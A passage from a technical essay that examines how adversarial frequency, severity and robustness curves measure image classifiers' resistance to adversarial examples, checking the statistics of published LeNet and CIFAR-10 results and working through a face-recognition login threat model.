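Training on the linear program's examples lowered the adversarial frequency from 7.15% to 5.03% as measured by the linear program, and from 1.32% to 1.12% as measured by L-BFGS. Bastani and colleagues conclude that this network learned to resist both kinds of adversarial example.

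This second conclusion is less secure. The fall to 5.03% is far too large to be chance, but the search that measured it also supplied the training examples. Bastani and colleagues set out to criticize this practice, and a reviewer told them that their own proposal was "not much different". The independent check is the L-BFGS count, which fell by only 20 images, or 1.3 standard errors. The true standard error may be smaller, because both networks were tested on the same images and the random errors partly cancel if the networks fail on many of the same ones. The paper does not report how many failures the two networks share. A third search, used in neither round of training, would have been a better test.

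The two sets of training examples also differed in the score margin they had to meet, as well as in the search that found them. MNIST pixels are whole numbers, and rounding an altered image to whole numbers often restores the network's original answer. Bastani and colleagues therefore required the target label's score to exceed every other score by a margin. This margin was 3.0 for the linear program's training examples but only 0.15 for the L-BFGS examples, because the L-BFGS search found significantly fewer examples with a larger margin. Bastani and colleagues also report that a small margin leads to a smaller improvement in robustness. Part of the advantage of training on the linear program's examples may therefore come from their margin, which was twenty times as large.

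Neither problem affects the finding about L-BFGS. Whichever training method is best, an apparent improvement of a quarter almost vanished when it was measured with a different search.

### Better frequency, worse severity

Two rounds of training on the linear program's examples improved frequency from 7.15% to 5.03% but worsened severity from 12.4 to 11.7 (lower is worse). The remaining vulnerable images may have become easier to fool, but this would need to be checked.

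Before training, 715 images had an average distance of 12.4, for a total of about 8,866. Afterwards, 503 images had an average of 11.7, for a total of about 5,885. If 212 images moved past the threshold and the other 503 stayed exactly where they were, the distances of those 212 before training totalled about 2,981, or about 14 each. That is above the old average of 12.4, so losing these images would lower the average and make severity worse, as it did for network C.

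The same figures also fit a less favourable explanation. If the 212 repaired images averaged 12.4, like the rest, then the average distance from the other 503 to their adversarial examples must have fallen by 0.7. The first explanation seems more plausible, since retraining presumably repairs images near the threshold first, but only an image-by-image comparison could show which is right.

On either account, the network improved overall. The area under the frequency curve up to 20, which is φ(ε − μ), fell from 0.54 to 0.42. Two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples lowered it only from 0.54 to 0.53.

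A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues had warned that a more robust network could score worse on severity, and suggested replacing severity with the average of ρ over all images, counting every robust image as zero. This average equals φ × μ, and it falls from 0.89 to 0.59 here. But it would also fall if the same images remained vulnerable and their adversarial examples moved closer. The proposal therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a lower value can mean that the network is more robust or less robust.

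### Two networks that severity is supposed to separate

Bastani and colleagues use severity to distinguish two networks with similar frequency. Measured with L-BFGS after two rounds, the network trained on L-BFGS examples has a frequency of 0.99% and a severity of 10.9, while the one trained on the linear program's examples has 1.12% and 12.2. They observe that the frequency curves cross, with the second network more robust at small thresholds and the first becoming slightly more robust as the threshold rises. They say the two measures capture this behaviour, since the first network has the better frequency and the second has the better severity.

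The frequencies are indeed similar. They correspond to 99 and 112 images, a difference of 0.9 standard errors if we treat the samples as independent. Because the test images were the same, the difference could still be statistically reliable, but only if at least 84 of the 99 images were also among the 112.

Severity depends on the same small numbers of images. Its standard error is s ÷ √k, where k is the number of vulnerable images and s is the standard deviation of their distances. The paper does not report s. Distances spread evenly between 0 and 20 would have a standard deviation of 5.8 and a mean of 10. The means here are somewhat higher, which suggests that the distances bunch towards the upper end, so 5 is a reasonable guess. The standard errors are then:

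- 5 ÷ √99 = 0.50 for the network trained on L-BFGS examples;
- 5 ÷ √112 = 0.47 for the network trained on the linear program's examples;
- √(0.50² + 0.47²) = 0.69 for the difference.

The difference of 1.3 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With a standard deviation of 5.8 it would be 1.6 standard errors, and with a standard deviation of 4 it would be 2.4. The difference may be real or due to chance. These standard errors account only for the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from a different random start would also change the results somewhat, and the paper reports only one network per row.

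The linear program also reverses the result. It gives a severity of 12.4 for the network trained on L-BFGS examples and 11.7 for the other network. With the same guess for the standard deviation, this difference of 0.7 is about 2.4 standard errors, because the severities are computed from 697 and 503 images. The difference is smaller than the 1.3 found with L-BFGS, but the statistical evidence for it is stronger. Bastani and colleagues still call these two severities "similar" and treat the difference of 1.3 as informative.

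Also, the two networks have similar frequencies only when measured by the search that misses most of their vulnerable images. Measured with the linear program, the frequencies are 6.97% and 5.03%, a difference of 5.8 standard errors. Frequency alone separates the networks, so the example is poor support for the claim that severity is useful when frequencies are close.

Halving the standard error of severity requires four times as many vulnerable images. For a network with a frequency of about 1%, that means 40,000 test images instead of 10,000. The problem is much smaller for a network that is often fooled, such as the CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, which was vulnerable on more than half of its test images.

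Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues later wrote a short summary of their work, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, which repeats the overfitting result and defines adversarial frequency but leaves out severity.

### Objections to the target label and to severity

Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, raise two objections to the 2016 method. One is that it searches only for the second most likely label. They argue that the most efficient direction often leads to a different label, even though the second most likely one seems a natural place to expect an adversarial example.

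A short calculation shows how this can happen. Inside a linear region, the gap between the scores of two labels changes by a fixed amount for each unit that a pixel moves. If every pixel moves by ε in the most damaging direction, the gap shrinks by ε × S, where S is the sum of the absolute differences between the two labels' weights. As long as the altered image stays within the region and the permitted pixel range, the distance to the other label is

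distance = gap in scores ÷ S

The second most likely label has the smallest gap, but it may also have a small S. Suppose the network gives a digit a score of 10 for "3", 8 for "5" and 7 for "8". If S is 0.1 for "5" and 0.5 for "8", the 2016 method would return the distance to "5", which is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20, even though the distance to "8" is only 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6.

The objection is correct, but solving nine linear programs per image instead of one would fix the problem and take about 13.5 seconds at LeNet's speed. The shortcut of solving only one can only make distances too large and frequency too low. It also doesn't favor the linear program over L-BFGS, since both searches targeted the same label.

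The other objection is that severity does not work with the signed gradient method, as Bastani and colleagues had already conceded in their footnote. This limitation comes from the search method, and a minimum-norm attack doesn't have it. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) add in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* that a single run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every threshold, whereas projected gradient descent, a common fixed-budget attack that takes repeated small steps, requires a separate run for each.

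Even the signed gradient can be used to estimate distances if its step size varies. Agarwal and colleagues describe attacks that keep the direction fixed and raise the noise level, up to a maximum, until the network's answer changes. The smallest level that changes the answer is an estimate of ρ. This estimate will often be too large, because the best direction for a small step may not be the best for a larger one, but it is enough to calculate severity.

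### Searching beyond one region

The restriction to one linear region was a more serious limitation than the single target label. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives a simple test for when one region is enough and applies it as part of a larger method. The test compares the distance to the nearest adversarial example inside the region with the distance to the region's nearest edge. If the adversarial example is closer, no example outside the region can be closer, so the distance is exact. Otherwise the method crosses the nearest edge, searches the region on the other side and repeats the comparison with the next edge. It stops after at most five neighbouring regions.

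In the one-pixel example, the linear program's result of 8 fails the test because the region ends at 12, only 2 away from the original pixel. A search on the other side finds the adversarial example at a distance of 4.5, which is exact because no other edge is closer. The 2016 paper does not report such a check, so readers cannot tell how many of its distances for LeNet were exact.

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, searched up to 1,531 regions for each image. Their method also begins with the image's own region, which they say contains the nearest adversarial example "in some cases". It then picks random points around the best adversarial examples found so far and solves the same kind of problem in the regions that contain those points. They measured changes by L2 distance, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those for LeNet.

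They tested the method on two MNIST networks small enough for an exact solver to find the true distances. On the first 50 test images, searching many regions and all nine target labels found the true minimum every time. The L-BFGS search, the kind Bastani and colleagues had used as their baseline, found distances that were 27% too large on average for the network with one hidden layer of 50 units, and one was 2.3 times the true value. For the network with two hidden layers, its distances were less than 2% too large on average.

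Larger networks need more searching. On an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on adversarial examples, Croce and Hein selected 79 images for which their method had done clearly worse than the Carlini–Wagner minimum-norm attack. They restarted the search six times from its own best result. After the restarts, their method did better than Carlini–Wagner on 24 of the 79 images. The fourth restart improved the result for one image by 46%. For some images, the first search had been insufficient even with more than a thousand regions.

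Croce and colleagues later made the method fast enough for networks with more than 2.5 million units, using up to 500 regions from each of several starting points. They compared it with other attacks on the first 500 MNIST test images. On an ordinarily trained network, the attacks gave similar results. At an L2 distance of 1.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, robust accuracy was 8.8% under the best of the other attacks and 7.8% under the region search. On a network trained to resist L-infinity changes, the results were very different. At a distance of 2, robust accuracy was 53.6% under the best of the other attacks and 3.2% under the region search.

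For the 2016 comparison, the size of any one error matters less than whether the errors are similar across networks. A search that missed the same share of vulnerable images in every network would still rank the networks correctly. But a search can be nearly right about one network and badly wrong about another, especially when one of them has been trained on adversarial examples. Training LeNet on the linear program's examples may have made some images robust, while for others it only moved the nearest adversarial examples into a neighbouring region that the linear program does not search. The fall from 7.15% to 5.03% would then overstate the improvement. Finding out by how much would require searching several regions for each image, or using a method such as the one in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019), which starts from a distance known to be safe and increases it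 until it reaches the true value.

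## CIFAR-10 classifiers with nearly equal frequency

LeNet failed on so few digits that chance could have produced some of its differences in severity. Networks that classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 fail much more often, so their severities are averages over thousands of images. This allows a fairer test of the claim that severity distinguishes networks with similar frequency. Two pairs of networks, from papers published in 2016 and 2020, have almost the same failure rate at the largest threshold reported. The first pair differs in severity in a way that is mostly not reflected in frequency. The second pair also differs in severity, but nearly all of that difference comes from ordinary mistakes.

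### One network before and after retraining

Bastani and colleagues also applied their method to a network-in-network, a 23-layer classifier that gets 91.31% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. They estimated distances and retrained the network for one round in the same way as for LeNet. Each search took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. At that speed, one machine would need six to nine days for the 50,000 training images. With a threshold of 20, the results were:

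| Network-in-network | Accuracy | Frequency | Severity | Area under the frequency curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 91.31% | 61.5% | 2.82 | 10.6 |
| After retraining | 90.35% | 59.6% | 3.88 | 9.6 |

The areas, which the paper does not report, follow from the other figures: 0.615 × (20 − 2.82) = 10.6 and 0.596 × (20 − 3.88) = 9.6.

Frequency fell by only 1.9 percentage points, which is 190 of the 10,000 test images and about 2.8 standard errors, so the change is probably real but small. Severity improved by more than a third. The paper doesn't report how widely the distances vary, but distances between 0 and 20 with a mean of m have a standard deviation of at most √(m(20 − m)), which is 7.0 before retraining and 7.9 after. Even with these maximum values, the standard error of the difference in severity would be only 0.14, and the observed difference of 1.06 is almost eight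 times as large.

Severity can also change because different images are vulnerable, as it did for network C in the ten-image example, but here that effect is too small to explain the result. Before retraining, 6,150 images had an average distance of 2.82, for a total of 17,343. Suppose that retraining moved 190 of them past the threshold, left all other distances unchanged and made no new image vulnerable. The average would rise most if those 190 had been the most fragile images, with distances near zero, but even then it would only reach 17,343 ÷ 5,960 = 2.91, compared with the actual 3.88. So the average distance of the images that stayed vulnerable must have grown by at least 0.97. If the 190 images had instead had distances close to 20, losing them would have lowered the average to 2.27, and the other distances must have grown by about 1.6 on average.

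This argument assumes that no robust image became vulnerable. If some did, new failures close to the threshold could also raise the average. But to explain the whole increase, about 290 images would have had to become vulnerable at a distance of almost exactly 20, while about 480 images with distances near zero became robust. This is mathematically possible but very unlikely.

About two-thirds of the fall in the area comes from the better severity and one-third from the better frequency. As Bastani and colleagues said it would, severity shows an improvement in this pair that comparing the frequencies, 61.5% and 59.6%, mostly misses.

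After the retraining, the network got 96 more unaltered images wrong than before. If its answers on all of those images are stable, those errors lower robust accuracy without adding to frequency. Robust accuracy would then have risen by only about 0.9 points instead of 1.9.

### The search probably missed many failures

The figures for both networks come from the search that also supplied the retraining examples. Bastani and colleagues checked their LeNet results with a second search, but they report no such check for the network-in-network. The distances may therefore have grown mainly for the kind of adversarial example that the linear program finds.

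*DeepFool* (2015) also gives reason to doubt the frequency of 61.5%. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard trained another network-in-network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a new minimum-norm method, also called DeepFool. The method treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary that this approximation predicts, and repeats until the network's answer changes. The L-infinity distance it found averaged 0.008 of an image's largest pixel value over the test images, or at most about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

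If more than about 10% of the images in *DeepFool* had needed a change above 20, those images alone would have pushed the average above 2, so that network's adversarial frequency at a threshold of 20 must have been about 90% or more. In the results of Bastani and colleagues, 38.5% of the images needed a change above 20, so the average over all images would be at least 0.615 × 2.82 + 0.385 × 20 = 9.4. The two networks were trained separately and had different accuracies (88.5% for the one in *DeepFool*), but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

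The more likely explanation is that the linear program searches only one linear region and misses failures outside it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same region, and found that in practice they do not. The network's behaviour was also less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

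Searching only one region can also affect the estimated severity. The program cannot find examples outside the region, so if the regions of a 23-layer network are small, the distances it finds will be small too. Retraining might have enlarged the regions and let the program find more distant examples, which would raise the estimated severity even if the true distances had not grown. Without a second search, the paper cannot rule this out.

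*DeepFool* provides some indirect support for a real improvement. It reports that retraining a network-in-network on DeepFool's examples raised the average L2 distance, relative to the size of the image, by about 40% and slightly reduced the test error, from 11.5% to 11.2%. But this gain, too, was measured with the attack that had supplied the training examples, and another experiment in the paper shows that such a measurement can mislead. When the network was retrained on examples from the fast gradient sign method and its robustness was tracked with both attacks, the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

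### What a threshold of 20 can show

The average vulnerable image in these networks needs a change of less than 4, so a threshold of 20 is more than five times the average. If the change needed to fool the network on an image triples from 2 to 6, the frequency at 20 stays the same. It changes only when an image crosses 20, and few of the vulnerable images can have been near that threshold. With an average of 2.82, at most 28% of them can lie beyond 10.

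The average frequency over thresholds from 0 to 20 (the area divided by 20) fell from 52.8% to 48.0%, a difference of 4.8 points. The gap between the two networks must therefore be at least 4.8 points at some threshold below 20, two and a half times the gap at 20. Bastani and colleagues note that the curves differ most at small thresholds.

So frequency could also have separated these networks at a lower threshold. Severity was useful here because it partly reflects the curve below the threshold, where the networks differed.

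A threshold of 20 may also suit digits better than photographs. Bastani and colleagues show one adversarial example in which a change of 17 turns a digit's label from 3 to 1, and another in which a change of 3 turns the label "automobile" into "truck". Risse and colleagues argue that researchers should choose thresholds to fit the properties of each dataset.

### Two networks that tie at 8/255

Risse and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five methods:

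- Plain training uses only unaltered images.
- Adversarial training uses images altered by projected gradient descent.
- Wong and Kolter's method minimizes a guaranteed upper limit on the loss under any small change.
- MMR+AT combines adversarial training with a maximum margin regularizer (MMR), an extra term in the loss that pushes both the decision boundary and the edges of the linear region away from each training image.
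- MMR-Universal applies such a term to two distance measures at once, in order to give guarantees for many.

The trained networks come from earlier work by Croce, Hein and co-authors. They are small, with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units.

Risse and colleagues report robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, for changes of 1, 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. At 8/255, adversarial training and MMR-Universal have nearly equal robust errors, 92% and 91%. The ordinary errors in the table below come from Croce and Hein's *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019). Subtracting them from the robust errors gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly at first but misclassifies after a small change.

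| | No change | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error, adversarial training | 27% | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust error, MMR-Universal | 47% | 54% | 74% | 91% |
| Right answers overturned, adversarial training | 0% | 11% | 41% | 65% |
| Right answers overturned, MMR-Universal | 0% | 7% | 27% | 44% |

Anyone who saw only the robust errors at 8/255 would call the networks equally robust. At 1/255, however, their robust errors are 16 points apart. Joining the three points with straight lines gives the area under each curve between 1/255 and 8/255. In units of 1/255, it is

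3 × (0.38 + 0.68) ÷ 2 + 4 × (0.68 + 0.92) ÷ 2 = 4.79

for adversarial training and

3 × (0.54 + 0.74) ÷ 2 + 4 × (0.74 + 0.91) ÷ 2 = 5.22

for MMR-Universal. Dividing by 7, the width of the interval, gives average robust errors of 68% and 75%. The area therefore separates two networks that the robust error at 8/255 does not.

MMR-Universal also appears to fail under smaller changes on average than adversarial training does. If an ordinary mistake counts as a failure at distance zero, adding the stretch from 0 to 1/255 brings the areas to 5.12 for adversarial training and 5.72 for MMR-Universal. Solving the area identity for severity, μ = ε − area ÷ φ, then gives 8 − 5.12 ÷ 0.92 = 2.4 for adversarial training and 8 − 5.72 ÷ 0.91 = 1.7 for MMR-Universal.

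But the difference disappears when the ordinary mistakes are left out. The areas above the ordinary error are 2.95 and 1.97, and the shares of overturned answers at 8/255 are 65% and 44%. The severities are therefore 8 − 2.95 ÷ 0.649 = 3.5 and 8 − 1.97 ÷ 0.440 = 3.5. Among right answers that a change of up to 8/255 can overturn, the average change needed is about the same for both networks. MMR-Universal looked worse because it gets 47% of the unchanged images wrong, and each of those mistakes was averaged in as a zero.

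The gap at 1/255 also comes from ordinary errors, which differ by 20 points, more than the gap of 16. Among the images that each network classifies correctly before any change, a change of 1/255 overturns 15% of the answers for adversarial training and 13% for MMR-Universal. At 4/255 the shares are 56% and 51%, and at 8/255 they are 89% and 83%. MMR-Universal has fewer correct answers, but they are slightly more stable at all three thresholds.

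This pair is weak evidence for severity. Adversarial training is still clearly the better choice at 1/255, where it gets 62% of the images right under attack, against 46%, but this is mainly an advantage in accuracy, which the ordinary error rate would have shown without any attack. The two networks may not have similar adversarial frequencies in the 2016 sense either, because that measure also includes wrong answers that a small change can alter, and the robust errors don't show how many there are.

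The comparison also uses only L-infinity distance, while MMR-Universal was designed to resist several kinds of change at once. Croce and Hein (2019) calculated an upper limit on robust error when an attacker may choose among L1, L2 and L-infinity changes. The limit is 64.6% for MMR-Universal and 100% for the network with adversarial training, and a limit of 100% guarantees nothing. An attack did not fool the network with adversarial training on every image, but no one could prove that a better attack wouldn't.

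### Rankings that reverse with the threshold

In the crossing among published networks mentioned earlier, adversarial training is ahead at 1/255 and Wong and Kolter's method is ahead at 8/255. These results depend on attacks, but Croce and Hein's results at 2/255 largely rule out the possibility that a better search would remove the reversal. For each network they give a lower limit, the share of images on which an attack succeeded or the network was already wrong, and an upper limit, the share they could not prove robust.

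| Training method | Ordinary error | Robust error at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.3% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Adversarial training | 27.1% | 52.5% to 88.5% |
| Wong and Kolter | 38.9% | 46.6% to 48.0% |
| MMR+AT | 35.4% | 48.7% to 54.2% |
| MMR-Universal | 47.0% | 63.8% |

Adversarial training makes fewer errors than Wong and Kolter's method on unchanged images, 27.1% against 38.9%. It makes more errors at 2/255, where the lower limit on its error rate, 52.5%, exceeds the upper limit for Wong and Kolter's method, 48.0%. No stronger attack could undo this reversal on the 1,000 images Croce and Hein tested. The 4.5-point gap between these limits is about two standard errors, so it might shrink or grow on a different sample, but the 19-point gap at 8/255 is in the same direction.

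The order of adversarial training and MMR-Universal at 2/255 is less certain. The lower and upper limits on the error for MMR-Universal are both 63.8%, while the true error for adversarial training could be anywhere from 52.5% to 88.5%. Adversarial training has the lower error only if attacks can fool it on less than about another 11% of the images.

The curves cross because the networks start with different ordinary error rates and their robust errors rise at different speeds. A network with few ordinary errors may have many correct answers that a small change can overturn, which makes its robust error rise steeply. The robust error of a network with more ordinary errors may rise more slowly. At a given threshold, the second network does better only if this slower rise has offset its higher starting error.

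The theorem by Risse and colleagues mentioned earlier concerns how often rankings can reverse. It covers any two finite sets of thresholds with no member in common. A small example with four points and thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 shows why it holds. We want classifier P to be more robust at 1 and 3, and classifier Q at 2 and 4. This happens if P's distances are 2, 2, 4 and 4, and Q's are 1, 3, 3 and 5.

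| Threshold | Points on which P fails | Points on which Q fails | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | P |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Q |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | P |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Q |

Such classifiers are easy to construct. The four points lie far apart, and both classifiers label them correctly. Each classifier also has a small patch at the required distance from each point, where its label differs from the point's. With more points, the same construction works for any finite list of thresholds, if each threshold has enough added failures for the classifier that should be less robust there. The theorem shows that results at a few thresholds never guarantee a ranking at any other threshold, but it doesn't show that real networks behave so erratically.

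With real networks, however, the ranking of two defences against an attack can depend on the threshold and on how many steps the attack may take. Dong, Fu and colleagues found this in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where they tested 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on the larger ImageNet collection, with 15 attacks. They conclude that one configuration is hardly enough to call one defence more robust than another, though earlier papers commonly relied on just one.

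The threshold used in training also matters. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that robustness "does not transfer across perturbation budgets", and attributes this to the mismatch between the changes used in training and testing. Its model trained with a threshold of 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale kept substantial robustness under larger changes. Comparing two networks only at the threshold used to train one of them can therefore favour that network.

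### The curve, the pair and the single number

Risse and colleagues found that 12 of the 22 papers they examined on adversarial robustness gave results for only one threshold. They recommend showing the whole curve, because a single point can't show where two networks' curves cross or whether a network's robustness ends just past the threshold used in training. The whole curve also lets readers choose the threshold that suits their own use.

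*Adversarial Robustness Curves* calls a curve that includes ordinary mistakes a robustness curve. It starts at the ordinary error rate. A margin curve excludes those mistakes, so it starts at zero, and it is the same as the frequency curve of the 2016 definitions. Plotting both would have shown how much of the gap between adversarial training and MMR-Universal was due to accuracy.

One run of a minimum-norm attack covers every threshold, so a full curve need not take much more work than a single point. With a fixed-budget attack, Dong and colleagues use binary search to look for the smallest successful threshold on each image. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses the same procedure for a later benchmark.

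*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) advises extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. This would have been a useful check on the network-in-network. Large enough changes can turn any photograph into one with a different label, so the true curve must reach 100%. The curve from a search confined to one linear region may level off well below that. This would show that the search had failed and that the remaining images might not be robust.

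A robustness curve still depends on how one measures distance. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* shows that for a linear classifier, changing from L-infinity to L2 distance only stretches the curve. With a curved decision boundary, the curve's shape can also change. In one example, every point lies at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary, so the L2 curve jumps from zero to one in a single step, while the L-infinity curve for the same points rises in several steps.

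Researchers often still want a single number, for example to rank models in a table. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) averages robust accuracy over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35, because training methods may behave differently under small and large changes. This is the same calculation that gave the averages of 68% and 75% above, but with accuracy instead of error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that the area under a curve of robust accuracy against threshold depends on accuracy on unchanged inputs. It therefore does not allow a fair comparison of models that start from different accuracies, as adversarial training and MMR-Universal do.

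*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) proposes an index for comparing networks whose error curves cross, though it measures robustness to random noise, not to deliberate attacks. A network scores 1 against another if its fitted error curve is lower throughout, 0 if it is higher throughout, and a value in between if the curves cross. An overall index summarizes the network's comparisons with all the others, so it can change when someone adds another network to the comparison.

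Frequency and severity together keep more than either frequency or the area alone, because they give both the height of the curve at the threshold and the area up to it. Sometimes this is enough to prove that two curves cross. If one network has the lower frequency at the threshold but the larger area below it, its curve must have been higher at some smaller threshold. For classifiers P and Q at a threshold of 4, the numbers are:

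| Classifier | Frequency | Severity | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Q | 75% | 2.3 | 1.25 |

Q has the better frequency but the larger area, so it looks more robust than P by the first measure and less robust by the second. The curves must therefore cross at least once below 4. Frequency and area together cannot show where the curves cross, or that the ranking of P and Q reverses three times.

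## A face-recognition login: when frequency should come first

Bastani and colleagues give the example of a security team that might need their measures to evaluate the risk of an attack with adversarial examples on a face-recognition login it is deploying. They don't work the example through, but it is a good test of their claim that frequency is usually the more important measure, because whether the claim holds depends on what an attacker can do.

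### The case for frequency

Their main reason is that a network with low frequency is robust on most inputs. For a login, this amounts to a guarantee. Suppose the true frequency at a threshold of 20 is 2%. Then an attacker who receives a random photo and can change each pixel by up to 20 succeeds at most 2% of the time, however good the attack is. Severity gives no such guarantee, because even a network with a severity of 19, just below the threshold, can be vulnerable on every photo.

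They also argue that the degree of robustness beyond the threshold does not matter. This is not directly a reason to prefer frequency, since both measures ignore distances beyond the threshold. But the argument extends to distances below the threshold: if changes of 3 and 18 are equally easy to make and hide, only the number of vulnerable photos matters.

Their remaining reason is that frequency corresponds to the accuracy figures in earlier papers, but that does not help determine which measure better describes the risk to a login.

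Frequency also counts every change of answer, and only some of these are break-ins. Suppose a test set has 500 photos of the account's owner and 500 of strangers. Small changes can get 40 of the owner's photos rejected and 10 of the strangers' photos accepted. The frequency is 5%, but only 2% of the strangers' photos can get in. If a second login has 10 vulnerable photos of the owner and 30 of strangers, its frequency is better, at 4%, although three times as many strangers' photos can get in. A security team should therefore calculate both measures on strangers' photos alone and count only the changes that let someone in. The next two subsections assume this has been done.

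### Attackers with equal and unequal budgets

Suppose an attacker receives a random stranger's photo, can change each pixel by at most b, and always finds an adversarial example if one exists within that budget. The attack succeeds exactly when ρ ≤ b, so its success rate is φ(b). If every attacker has a budget of ε, the success rate is φ(ε), and severity gives no further information about it.

Now suppose that budgets are spread evenly from 0 to ε and have nothing to do with which photo an attacker receives. For a photo at distance ρ within the threshold, the share of attackers with a large enough budget is (ε − ρ) ÷ ε. For a photo beyond the threshold, it is zero. Averaging over all photos gives E[ max(ε − ρ, 0) ] ÷ ε. The expected value is the area under the frequency curve, φ(ε) × (ε − μ(ε)), so

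Pr[success] = φ(ε) × (1 − μ(ε)/ε)

Severity now matters as much as frequency. Take two fictitious logins, J and K, and a threshold of 20:

| Login | Frequency | Severity | Success rate if every budget is 20 | Success rate if budgets are spread from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10% | 18 | 10% | 10% × (1 − 18/20) = 1% |
| K | 4% | 4 | 4% | 4% × (1 − 4/20) = 3.2% |

K is the safer choice in the first case and J in the second. A security team is unlikely to know the exact distribution of budgets, but it may be able to estimate what share of attackers can use the full 20. If that share is p and the other attackers' budgets are spread evenly, the success rates are 1% + 9% × p for J and 3.2% + 0.8% × p for K. These are equal at p = 2.2 ÷ 8.2, or about 27%. Above that, K is safer, and the ranking by frequency is correct.

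If all attackers have the same budget and it is below the threshold, frequency and severity only put limits on the success rate. At a budget of 10, J's success rate is at most 2%, because no more than a fifth of its vulnerable photos can lie within 10. If more did, the average could not reach 18, since the rest lie at 20 or less. K's success rate is at least 2.4%, because if more than 40% of its vulnerable photos lay beyond 10, the average would exceed 4. J is therefore definitely safer against these attackers. At a budget of 15, J's success rate is at most 4% and K's is at least 2.9%, so either could be safer.

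The assumption that attackers always find an adversarial example also favours frequency. Suppose every attacker has a budget of 20, but the search returns changes 20% larger than necessary. The search then succeeds only on photos within a distance of 16.7. By the same reasoning, attackers' success rate against J falls from 10% to at most 6%, while their rate against K stays above 3%. Severity can therefore matter even when budgets are equal, because attackers have less room for error on a photo at distance 19 than on one at distance 4.

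### An attacker who picks the photo

So far, chance has decided which photo the attacker gets. An attacker who has n photos and needs only one of them to work succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − φ)ⁿ

if the photos are independent and the budget is ε. With ten photos, that is 65% for J and 34% for K. With a hundred, it is 98% for K and almost 100% for J. K still has the better frequency, but this no longer helps its owner much. The formula overstates the risk if the photos resemble each other, as ten pictures of the same person do. A limit on login attempts helps only if the attacker cannot test the photos elsewhere first, for instance on a copy of the network.

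If the collection is large enough, all that matters is the distance of its most vulnerable photo, which neither measure gives. K's smallest distance is at most 4, because a minimum cannot exceed the mean. J's could be anywhere from 1 to 17. For example, if one of a hundred vulnerable photos lies at distance 1 and the rest average 18.2, the severity is still about 18. Using the smallest distance in the test set instead is unsafe, because an attacker with a larger collection will probably find an even more vulnerable photo. The frequency curve at small distances is more informative than its height at 20, because it shows how common very fragile photos are.

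*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a realistic case. Cameras watch a restricted area for the faces of people on a blacklist, and a group of those people want to get any one member inside. They can choose who goes and which disguise to wear, so the success rate for a random member in a random disguise would badly understate the risk.

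### Whether real attackers keep to small changes

Gilmer and colleagues go further and question whether the threshold has much to do with security. They list well over fifty papers that follow what they call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it by at most ε. Adversarial frequency is defined by the same rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small for a person to notice, and found no compelling case. Attackers would often benefit from subtle changes, but they could usually still succeed with an obvious change or start from a different input.

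"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what limits them. Some must preserve the content of a particular input. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter, but can crop it oddly because viewers will put up with that. Others can submit anything that does not look suspicious. Spammers can submit anything that carries their payload. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition has no limit at all, since nobody is watching and there is no original photo to compare the input with.

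Several papers on defending against small changes cite as motivation an earlier study that fooled a face-recognition system with a pair of glasses. The pixels that glasses cover can change by far more than 20, so the attack's L-infinity distance would usually be well above the threshold. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that an attacker at a guarded checkpoint would choose the glasses, because a good prosthetic disguise could fool the guard as well as the camera.

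This objection applies to the login example. A limit on the size of the change protects the login only if someone would notice a larger change, and they could notice it only if they knew what the attacker looked like before, which usually nobody at a login does. A guard who compared the attacker with the photo on file would see the wrong person whether the pixels had changed by 5 or by 50.

Their experiment on MNIST shows that a defence can work well within ε and still fail outside it. They attacked the strongest defence of the time, whose designers had trained it against pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Nobody had broken it within that limit. They kept every pixel within two steps of a bright one unchanged, so the digit stayed readable, and changed the rest of the background freely. The attack succeeded every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked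 well. This required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs and hope that the network makes an ordinary mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences against small changes increase the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier. In a login, such a defence would improve adversarial frequency but cause the network to accept more strangers who submit unaltered photos.

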